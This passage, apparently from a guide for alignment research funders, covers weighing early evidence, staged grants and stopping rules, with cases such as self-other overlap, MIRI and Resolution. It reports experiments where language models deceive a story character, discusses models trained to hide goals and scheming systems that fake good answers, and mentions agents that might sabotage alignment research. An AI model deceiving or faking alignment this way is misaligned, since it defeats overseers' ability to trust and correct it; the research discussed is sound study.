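The grant costs $400,000 and breaks even at a 2% chance of success. After a failure on the 60/40 test, its expected value would still be about $404,000, so the funder would make the grant either way and has no reason to pay for the test. The 80/20 test can change the decision. Without it, the grant has an average net gain of $200,000. If the funder pays for the full project only after a pass, which happens about 22% of the time, the average net gain rises to about $393,000 before the cost of the test. The 80/20 test is therefore worth up to about $190,000 to the funder.

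Funders tend to neglect the second number in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the same result if the theory were wrong. Researchers explain why their theory predicts a result but seldom estimate this probability. It helps to ask a sceptic to estimate it before anyone sees the results.

Selective reporting can make a good test much less informative. If the researchers run five independent versions of the 80/20 test and report only the best result, 67% of unsound agendas will have at least one pass, along with nearly all sound ones. A reported pass then raises the estimate from 3% to 4.4%, the same as a pass on the 60/40 test. If the researchers report everything, two passes on independent tests raise the estimate from 3% to 33%. But tests are rarely independent, and a second game that differs from the first only in colour adds almost nothing.

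### Six kinds of early evidence

The table ranks the usual kinds of early evidence in alignment by how well they separate sound agendas from unsound ones, from most to least informative. The order is a rule of thumb, since a careful toy experiment can be better than a careless replication.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by outsiders | The result doesn't depend on one team's choices | Outsiders copy the original set-up, including its flaws |
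| Gain over a simple baseline | The idea adds something that an easier method doesn't | Researchers tune their own method and neglect the baseline |
| Toy-model experiment | The proposed mechanism can work somewhere | It stops working in larger models or realistic tasks |
| Formal result | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Real systems don't meet the assumptions |
| Adoption by others | Other researchers find the idea useful | They build on the idea without testing it |
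| Praise | A knowledgeable person sees no obvious flaw | Praise costs the speaker nothing |

Even a replication can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its scores on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they made their own. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for the other models, or that newer models had less room to improve. A funder can conclude that the effect exists outside OpenAI, but can't tell how widely it applies.

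A funder reading about a toy experiment needs to know what the researchers didn't test. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that training models on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AI might do the opposite. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* lists what this work hadn't examined: whether the effect holds in the most advanced models, whether it survives later stages of training, and how it changes behaviour in realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent. A funder could ask the same three questions about most experiments on small models.

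In agent foundations, a formal result may be the only early evidence. A theorem is more informative if a sceptic had predicted that nobody could prove it, and less informative if the researchers chose their definitions to make the proof work.

Researchers can widely adopt an idea long before it is well tested. In interpretability, for example, many accept superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the research that helped popularise it, now argues that networks mostly don't do this. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Cammarata examined an open model, Qwen3-32B, and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes the conclusion as a working hypothesis, and it may be wrong. But if researchers can still dispute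 such a basic assumption, its popularity was never strong evidence that it was true.

Praise is more informative when it comes from someone who dismisses most ideas. In *WynnWillow's Shortform*, WynnWillow (2026) recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, saying that self-other overlap was "not a totally stupid idea". WynnWillow wondered whether the field had badly underinvested in it. From Yudkowsky, the remark is close to praise, but the report is a second-hand memory, and someone could say the same of an idea with a 1% chance of working.

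### Why early reception is a poor guide

Citations and prestigious publications are especially unreliable guides to the value of novel work, though they are tempting to use because they can be counted. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that novel papers gain citations slowly and appear in less prestigious journals. They followed the citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, across all disciplines, which let them see which papers gained recognition late. They caution against having people from a single discipline judge novel work.

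A slow start is common among both good and bad novel work, so it is only weak evidence against an agenda. Suppose that 70% of sound but unusual agendas have few citations after two years, as do 80% of unsound ones. A funder who gives an agenda a 3% chance of being sound should then lower that estimate only to 2.6% if the agenda has few citations, and raise it only to 4.4% if it has many.

Wang and colleagues studied journal articles, whereas alignment researchers often react to a forum post within days. But they may react before they understand the idea, and nobody has measured whether the first comments on an alignment idea predict how it turns out. A funder can also check whether other people have started working on similar questions, even if they don't cite the original. Franzoni and Veugelers report that novel papers tend to have more close neighbours among later publications, which suggests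 that their authors were ahead of their peers. But this sign also takes time to appear.

Opinions of an idea also change once someone has carried it out. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers and gave each a randomly assigned idea, written either by another expert or by a language model. Reviewers had rated the ideas beforehand, and reviewers then rated the finished research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score:

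| What reviewers rated | Change for AI-written ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI-written ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards the averages were 4.13 and 4.78, but this second difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers who saw only an idea often had to speculate about whether it would work, while those who saw the finished research could examine its results and applied a stricter standard of rigour.

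A high score for a proposal is therefore weaker evidence if a language model came up with the idea. The experts' ideas kept most of their scores on average, but that doesn't show that the individual ratings held up. If half the ideas had gained two points and the other half had lost two, the average would not have changed, and the first ratings would have been nearly useless for choosing between them. The study covers ideas that one researcher could carry out, so it is only indirect evidence about agendas that take a team several years.

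### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap illustrates how a funder might read early results, because its first experiments were cheap and their numbers look very good. The idea comes from neuroscience research on a brain region involved in empathy, where responses to one's own experiences and to other people's overlap more in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits. AE Studio's researchers reasoned that a model must represent someone differently from itself to deceive them, so making its representations of itself and others more alike should make it more honest.

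*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) tested this with a story about a burglar called Bob. One room holds an expensive object and another a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. In the story, the model and Bob both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. If the model recommends the room with the cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

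For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one person. In one version the model plans a theft and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to him. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded its internal activity at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the mean squared difference

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

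where *s*ᵢ and *o*ᵢ are the *n* matching values from the "self" and "other" prompts. They never trained the model directly on honest answers. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. They then tested every trained copy on 250 versions of the story with new rooms and objects, and on two different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

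| Share of deceptive answers | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar story, with a prompt asking for honesty | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar story, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt and escape room. The larger models' improvement on these stories is probably the best evidence for the agenda, because neither story appeared in the training prompts. Mistral, the smallest model, barely improved on the treasure hunt, so it learned something much narrower.

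Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a tiny network that steers a blue agent in a simple game. The blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, while a red agent doesn't and follows the blue one. They first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. When they added the overlap training and kept that reward, the blue agent behaved much more like one trained without a reward for deception.

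They could also tell deceptive agents from honest ones by measuring overlap, with 94% accuracy after a few hundred episodes of the game and 100% after more. But we would expect the same result even if overlap had nothing to do with honesty. An honest agent in this game can go straight to the goal and ignore the red agent, so its internal activity should change little when the red agent comes into view.

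A more general objection is that a useful AI system has to distinguish itself from others. If a user asks it to book a doctor's appointment, the appointment should be for the user, not the AI. Carauleanu and colleagues tested part of this by asking where Bob believes an object is when he and the model have seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95% of the time. So the trained models can still track Bob's beliefs, but the test doesn't show whose wishes they would serve.

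The trained models may also have learned something other than honesty. A thief choosing a room for himself will pick the one with the expensive object. Training makes the model treat Bob's question more like that choice, so the model may give Bob the right room because it no longer fully distinguishes who is asking. In one published example, Mistral correctly pointed Bob to the dining room after training, then explained that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". A model that had become honest would probably give a better reason.

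The baseline is also weak, because Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method on the language models only with one sentence asking the model to be honest with Bob. The obvious comparison is ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers to the same story. If that works as well and transfers as far, the overlap adds nothing. Another useful control would train the model to treat two unrelated prompts alike, to test whether any disturbance of that layer makes the deceptive answers disappear.

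Some of the measurements are also shaky. With only two rooms, a model that guesses at random will look deceptive half the time. Mistral's rate of deceptive answers before training ranged from 40% to 86% as the researchers changed Bob's name and reworded the story, and the workshop version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model. The larger models' results are much steadier. But for Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap across the whole network didn't change, even though its deceptive answers fell from 100% to 9.4%. When they looked at a different set of layers, they found a clear increase in overlap. They may have been right to look there, but a researcher who can choose the measure after seeing the result is more likely to find support for the theory.

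Self-other overlap also hasn't met AE Studio's own standard of improving capabilities along with alignment. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability, Mistral's score hardly changed, Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40, and CalmeRys's fell from 8.96 to 8.5. A developer might accept these small losses for a large gain in honesty.

Supporters and critics disagree most about what would happen in a system capable of scheming. Supporters say that training that only rewards good answers will fail once a model can fake them, and that changes to how the model represents other people should be harder to fake. Critics reply that a capable system would still distinguish itself from other people, and might abandon the habit once it reflected on its goals. The experiments can't settle this, because the models' motive to deceive came from their instructions. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing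 models that have to hide their intentions for long periods.

A funder should therefore separate the claim that the method changes the answers in these stories, which is clearly true, from the claim that it would keep a capable model honest when lying would serve the model's own goals. The second claim is the one that matters for safety, and many methods that would fail to do this could still have produced the same early results. If the funder thinks that 90% of sound methods and 45% of unsound ones would produce these results, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an initial estimate of 3% that the method is sound rises to about 6%.

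This makes a harder test more attractive. The funder could pay researchers to compare overlap training with ordinary fine-tuning on models that other people have trained to hide a goal, using kinds of deception that were left out of training for both methods. Researchers at Anthropic used a similar design for lie detectors, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the rest, after earlier detectors had failed to generalise from one kind to another. Suppose half of sound methods and a tenth of unsound ones would pass. A pass would raise the estimate from 6% to about 24%, while a failure would lower it only to about 3%, since a sound method might easily fail a difficult test at this stage.

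Work on the idea has continued. A reply to WynnWillow lists a new organisation's website and an August 2026 post that, according to its title, found less deception at scale but uneven generalisation. The first results suggested roughly this outcome, because Mistral behaved so differently in the two new stories.

### Cheap tests by AI agents

Funders often lack early evidence because nobody has had time to run the experiment. For some agendas, AI agents can now run it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. The agents' best methods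 also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, against 20% for the researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. A funder that only wants an experiment done may not mind, because cheap retries are much of what it would be paying for. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier study of a single well-specified problem, 800 hours of agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, $5,000 would buy more than 200 hours.

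Self-other overlap is close to ideal for AI agents to test, since deception already has benchmarks and the training takes minutes. An agent could run the missing comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and try many kinds of deception. The theory of goals would also suit agents, as long as the two researchers wrote down their predictions before the agents trained the networks. Some deep learning theory makes predictions that agents could check in the same way. Brain-like AGI safety is harder, because an agent can search published neuroscience for evidence of a proposed circuit but can't do the missing experiment on a brain. In agent foundations, an agent might prove a theorem, but no benchmark measures whether a definition of "goal" is right.

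Even where agents can run the test, the funder has to design it carefully. An agent that tries a hundred variations will probably find one that passes, whether or not the idea is sound, so the final test should use data the agent has never seen, as Chen and colleagues' did. The funder also has to stop the agent from dropping the idea. When Chen and colleagues started their agents off with the human researchers' ideas, performance didn't improve. An agent that only has to raise a score could therefore abandon self-other overlap and succeed with something else, and the funder would learn nothing about overlap. A failure would also be ambiguous unless someone checked that the agent had implemented the method properly.

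Cheap agents also raise the standard for a promising result. If an agent can find, within a few days, a method that removes most of a model's measured deception, then beating the untrained model is weak evidence for a new method. The fair comparison is with the best method that agents can find for the same money.

Measurable failures are easier to deal with because a bad method gets a bad score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper, argues that undetected errors are a concern where no such score exists. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. People would then trust a system they had failed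 to align.

A funder that relies on agents will therefore collect evidence much faster for some agendas than for others, and the others may start to look weak. But if nobody could have run an easy test of an agenda, its lack of results is equally likely whether it is sound or not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the funder should not change its estimate.

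## Deciding when to continue, expand or stop

A funder considering the $400,000 request for the theory of goals can first give the two researchers $100,000 to develop the theory and test it on small networks, then pay the other $300,000 only if the theory passes. Whether this is better than paying for everything at once depends mostly on the test.

With the 80/20 test, 80% of sound agendas and 20% of unsound ones would pass. The funder still thinks there is a 3% chance that the theory is sound. The chance that it is sound and passes is 3% × 80% = 2.4%, and the chance that it is unsound and passes anyway is 97% × 20% = 19.4%. The funder therefore makes the second payment 21.8% of the time, at an average cost of $65,400. Success is worth $20 million, so the average benefit is 2.4% of that, or $480,000. The net gain is

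$480,000 − $100,000 − $65,400 = $314,600.

Funding the project outright gains $200,000. The same calculation for the 60/40 test gives a very different answer:

| | 80/20 test | 60/40 test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theory is sound and passes | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Chance of any pass | 21.8% | 40.6% |
| Average benefit | $480,000 | $360,000 |
| Average cost | $165,400 | $221,800 |
| Net gain if the funder stops after a failure | $314,600 | $138,200 |
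| Net gain if the funder continues whatever happens | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The 60/40 test does badly because a funder who stopped after a failure would abandon 40% of sound agendas. Even after a failure, the theory is worth about $404,000, and finishing the work costs only $300,000. The first $100,000 has been spent whatever the funder does next, so the break-even chance has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. The funder should therefore carry on even if the agenda fails this test. A test that is equally good at passing sound agendas and failing unsound ones has to be right about 67% of the time before a failure justifies stopping.

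The test also has to come early. Suppose the researchers ran the 80/20 test only after spending $250,000. A failure would cut the chance of success to 0.77%, worth about $153,000, but the remaining work would cost only $150,000. Finishing the work would still be worthwhile, so the test would save no money.

Funding a project in stages can make a bad bet worthwhile. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. An investor who provides all the money at once loses $1 million on average. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of showing that the start-up's real chance of success is 10%, and otherwise shows that it is zero. If the result is positive, the $11 million investment is worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. Because there is a 10% chance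 of that result, the investor could pay up to $8.9 million for the experiment.

The same reasoning helps with the disagreement between two reviewers who put the theory's chance of success at 3% and 1.8%. They would reach opposite decisions about funding the theory outright, because at 1.8% that loses $40,000 on average. But both would approve the first payment of staged funding with the 80/20 test, because staged funding gains about $125,000 on average even at 1.8%.

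### Writing the stopping rule

The funder should write the stopping rule before the grant begins, while nobody knows whom the result will favor. For the theory of goals, the researchers could predict which of two goals each of 40 small networks will acquire, and send the funder their predictions. Someone outside the team would then train the networks. If at least 26 predictions were right, the funder would pay the remaining $300,000 within a month; otherwise it would stop funding the work. If more than ten networks acquired neither goal, the test wouldn't count and the funder would pay for one repeat.

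A person guessing at random would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. An unsound theory could pass more often, because it might describe a pattern in small networks that disappears in large ones. The provision for a repeat also matters because without it, the researchers and the funder would have to argue about an unclear result after seeing it.

Agent foundations research rarely produces 40 predictions. A rule for this work could instead require that, by a fixed date, two outsiders can apply the team's definition of a goal and agree on which of several systems have goals. That would be a weaker test of whether the agenda is sound, so by the arithmetic above, failing it should perhaps lead to a smaller grant instead of ending the work.

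### ARPA-E usually changes projects instead of ending them

At ARPA-E, the American energy research agency whose programme directors can overrule reviewers, directors meet each team at least every quarter. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of the National Academies' 2017 assessment of the agency, reports that directors ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, about 6%. All but three of those 25 were red at the end. But 39% of projects were red in at least one quarter, and a red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter.

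ARPA-E doesn't automatically end a project after two red quarters in a row. The National Academies' committee thought this was sensible, because a lead researcher's illness can delay work that is otherwise going well. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. On average, projects also gained six months and $200,000, on top of an average award of $2.3 million.

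Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results such as papers. This fits with directors having cut the right projects, but a team with less time and money would produce less anyway, and nobody saw what the projects would have done with their full budgets.

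A new grantmaker with no attachment to a project may not find it any easier to stop. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the change made no detectable difference to whether a project ended early. But only 25 projects ended early, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

In a 2018 paper on the "ARPA model", Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and colleagues argue that this kind of management needs a mission with measurable goals and a way to track progress towards them. They consider it a poor fit for basic research, such as an effort to understand the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how much scientists understand. By that standard, the theory of goals is a reasonable candidate for ARPA-E's methods, at least while it makes predictions about networks, but agent foundations mostly isn't.

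### Venture capitalists also find it hard to stop

Venture capitalists invest in stages because they can't tell early on which companies will succeed. At one successful firm that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, the partners' first ratings of start-ups correlated only 0.1 with the companies' eventual performance, and nearly 60% of the firm's investments lost money. A large part of the job is therefore to stop funding weak companies early, and investors have a strong financial reason to do this well.

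Venture capital firms tend to continue investing for too long. Guler's *Throwing good money after bad?* (2007) studied American venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004 and found that firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, although the expected returns were falling. Guler attributes this partly to politics inside the firms and to pressure from other investors, not just to individuals' reluctance to admit a mistake. A related study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), found that signs of progress such as patents predicted how firms invested in companies that turned out well, but not in those that turned out badly.

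Alignment funders face similar pressures to keep funding a project. A grantmaker who championed an agenda may have to defend it to colleagues, and a funder that stops paying may damage a project that other funders still support. A funder could reduce the effect of these pressures by asking, at every renewal, whether it would approve the next payment if a stranger proposed the remaining work today. It would then ignore the money already spent but still count what the researchers have learned.

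Staging can also change which projects get initial funding. Cloud computing made it much cheaper to start and test an internet company. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors responded by making more small investments, which they supervised little and were more likely to abandon. The share of innovation in complex technologies fell, because early experiments in those technologies cost more and reveal less.

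The same could happen in alignment as AI agents make some experiments very cheap. Self-other overlap would get many first grants because an agent can test it in days, while brain-like AGI safety, which is harder to test, would get few. A funder that stages all its grants should therefore check whether it is increasingly favouring agendas that are easy to test, and reserve some money for those whose first informative result will cost more.

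### When reviews push researchers towards safe work

The main objection to staged funding is that researchers who lose their income if they fail a review have a reason to choose a test they expect to pass. This concern is also the basis of the argument for tolerating early failure. NIH grants with riskier results were less likely to be renewed. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite studies in which academics moved further from their earlier research and produced more novel work after getting tenure.

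This effect could remove most of the benefit of staging. Suppose the two researchers worry about their jobs and replace the 80/20 test with one that 95% of sound agendas and 80% of unsound ones would pass. The funder's average gain would fall from about $315,000 to $229,000, only slightly more than it would gain by funding the whole project at once.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who commit to tolerating failure become less willing to back experimental start-ups, because they can't get out when the first results are bad. An alignment funder that promised never to stop supporting an agenda would probably also choose safer agendas, or none.

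A better solution is to protect the researchers while keeping the right to stop the project. Guaranteeing both researchers three months' salary would cost $40,000 if each earns $80,000 a year. The funder would pay this only after a failure, so the expected cost is about $31,000, which reduces the gain from staging to $283,000. The guarantee is worth it if it persuades the researchers to keep the harder test. The funder can also promise that a failed prediction won't count against them when they apply with a different idea.

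Staging has another drawback when the team can't wait for a decision. Researchers may take other jobs during a slow review, or the funder may run short of money, which is a particular risk if its money depends on AI companies' share prices. If a team that passes the 80/20 test has more than about a 28% chance of breaking up before the second payment, the funder would do better to fund the project outright.

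ARPA-E avoids part of this problem by setting aside the full cost of a project at the start, often three years of funding, because Congress could cut the agency's budget to zero in any year. Its directors can still end the project early. A private funder could do the same by putting the second $300,000 in reserve when it makes the first payment.

Funding in stages suits work that has a cheap, informative early test, especially if the work can pause without losing people. It suits a theorist much less if their first useful result may take three years. A funder that wants to support such a theorist should probably choose a period whose full cost it can afford to lose, and leave the researcher alone until it ends.

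### MIRI and agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of the early work on agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought particularly noteworthy, and Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review four of them. The outside academics didn't review the fifth, on "logical induction", because it was unpublished. One Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

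Reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers disagreed about whether the agenda could ever be valuable, but they strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, bad reviews were almost as likely for a sound agenda as for an unsound one, so they were weak evidence. Open Philanthropy admitted that it couldn't find a compelling alternative way to judge.

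Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment, valued MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and wanted some researchers who thought differently from everyone else. It also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years' time without a stronger case for the research. This was a kind of stopping rule, but a vague one, because Open Philanthropy didn't say what a stronger case would look like.

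In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical, on balance, because of its advisers' opinions.

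The review was new evidence, since no outside academic had assessed logical induction the year before. But a funder that keeps looking for an eminent supporter will also find one for many unsound agendas. It should decide in advance how many reviewers to ask and count the ones who weren't impressed. In 2019 a separate committee recommended a further $2.65 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2019).

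MIRI eventually ended its agent foundations programme. From 2017 it had focused mainly on a different, engineering-heavy set of research directions. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this effort had "largely failed". MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) says the organisation began to scale back alignment research around that time. It explains that MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

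The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results soon enough. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, senior leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that MIRI would host but others would fund. They decided against both, and the researchers planned to continue on their own.

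Some people close to MIRI still valued the work. One employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI, which was campaigning to halt AI development so that humanity would have more time, wouldn't keep going with the research that people would need to do in that time.

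The 2016 reviewers and MIRI's leaders may have disagreed less than it seems. The reviewers were especially doubtful about the work if transformative AI was less than 20 years away, and in a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI could therefore stop the work because it was too slow, without deciding that its central ideas were wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

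In 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, its tool for finding readable features inside a network, on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds missing from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, did better and needed little compute. The team published the results and gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but kept them as one of its tools.

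In December 2025 the team argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from problems that matter for safety and check their progress on measurable tasks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied that the more ambitious goal of fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing. The probe experiment doesn't settle that dispute, because a probe needs examples of what it should find. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about methods for finding problems nobody has thought of yet.

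The decision was probably easier for this team than it would be for a grant-funded group. Its members were company employees who could move to other interpretability work, and the same people who had put work into the method ran the comparison and decided what to do next. An independent team might have lost its funding by publishing the same result.

### Expanding after a good result

If the theory of goals passes the 80/20 test, its chance of success rises from 3% to 11%. Under the logarithmic formula for dividing a budget, the best amount to spend on an agenda is roughly proportional to its promise, so passing the test would justify nearly four times as much money.

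If a theory passes a test on small networks, the funder shouldn't necessarily spend all the follow-up funding on more people doing the same work. The theory may still fail on the largest models, and developers may not use it even if it holds. It makes sense to fund a test on larger models next, and to hire more theorists only if that goes well.

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, the alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is a much larger example of a staged commitment. Resolution was set up in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), and announced the grant the next month. The grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base includes a small budget for grants to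 other researchers. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

About a third of the money therefore depends on whether Resolution can use it, not on whether the research works. This protects Coefficient from paying for unfilled positions and unused computers, and Resolution's researchers don't have to produce quick results to unlock the rest. But good hiring is weak evidence for an agenda, since a well-funded organisation with a respected leader could probably recruit excellent people to work on an idea that fails.

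Neither organisation's announcement includes a research result that would reduce or end the grant. Coefficient Giving says it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction, and this grant fits that approach. Resolution says it may find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. That would be valuable, but it makes failure hard to define. The two organisations could still agree privately on which obstacles would make them change direction.

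Coefficient will face a harder decision when Resolution's money runs out. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources after showing success with theory and experiments that AI systems partly carry out. Until then, Coefficient is its only funder. If Coefficient lost confidence in the work, it might still hesitate to stop because Resolution would have few other funders to approach. A smaller funder could help by agreeing early to pay for an independent assessment of Resolution's work before Coefficient decides whether to renew.

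### A failed agenda, a failed team or a changed world

Before stopping, a funder should work out what went wrong, because the answer determines what is worth keeping.

| What went wrong | Typical signs | What may be worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda failed | A central assumption proves false, or several capable teams get the same bad result | The researchers, working on another question |
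| The team failed | The researchers never run the agreed test, or others succeed with the same idea | The agenda, with different people |
| The world changed | The work is sound but will come too late, or companies now build a different kind of system | The results, and perhaps one person to keep the work alive |

In the example, a bad result on the 80/20 test doesn't show whether the theory is wrong or the researchers applied it badly. The funder could ask an outsider to make new predictions from the written theory. If the outsider predicts well, the researchers probably applied it badly. If the outsider can't tell what the theory predicts, the researchers haven't yet produced a testable theory, and a short extension to write it out may be better than stopping.

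When an agenda disappoints, researchers and funders will tend to favour the explanation that suits them. Researchers can say they needed more time, and a funder that wants to leave can say the agenda never made sense. MIRI's history shows how several causes can overlap. Its 2017 research directions had disappointed its own leaders, it had come to expect AGI sooner, and policy work had started to look more promising. Treating its 2024 decision as proof that agent foundations had failed would ignore the reasons MIRI gave.

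Changes in the world can also make a successful agenda less valuable. If a new kind of AI system replaced today's neural networks, a theory that perfectly predicted the goals of neural networks would lose most of its value. A funder should therefore review both the probability and the value of success at each stage. If success became worth only $2 million, an 11% chance of it would be worth $220,000, less than the $300,000 needed to finish.

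### Exit grants, negative results and reopening

An exit grant is a final payment that gives researchers time to write up their work and find other work to do. Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers who left MIRI, described the need for one in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the decision about the team's future, and later on grant applications and a job search. He had been out of work for more than a month, had no new funding, and asked readers to support him with monthly donations.

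Funders can reduce the disruption of ending a grant by deciding early whether to renew it. They should pay an exit grant if the work failed despite an honest effort or if circumstances changed, since neither is the researchers' fault. If the researchers concealed results or never did the work, a short notice period is enough.

The exit grant should also pay for a report on what failed. Suppose writing one costs $10,000. If there is more than a 10% chance that another funder would otherwise spend $100,000 repeating the same test, the report saves more than it costs on average. It should include the original predictions, the data and code, and the assumption the researchers now think was wrong. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers tested the idea properly.

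Funders can publish their own doubts as well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy released anonymized outside reviews of MIRI's published papers, along with MIRI's predictions about the review and MIRI's later comments. Other donors could then check the criticism instead of relying on the size of the grant. Publishing doubts probably takes more courage when the funder ends its support completely, since the researchers may need to persuade someone else to pay.

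The final report should say what would justify starting again. After a failure on the 80/20 test, finishing the theory of goals is worth only about $153,000, so spending $300,000 on it would be a waste. It would be worth finishing if AI agents could do the same work for $150,000. The funder could write down that price, choose someone to check once a year whether the work can be done for that amount, and keep the code usable.

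Agent foundations may already warrant this kind of review. MIRI stopped supporting it in 2024 because its leaders thought it would take too long. Two years later, Resolution argued that the most advanced AI systems could make real theoretical progress, and that it was time to automate alignment research. If Resolution is right, some of the work that MIRI dropped might now be fast enough. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by asking the former team which unfinished problem AI would help with most, and paying for a few months' work on it.

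## Auditing a funder's own record

Once people know how a project turned out, they tend to remember having expected it. A funder that wants to learn from its decisions, including its rejections, therefore has to write down what it believed when it made them.

### What to record

A useful record fits on half a page. For the theory of goals, it might look like this:

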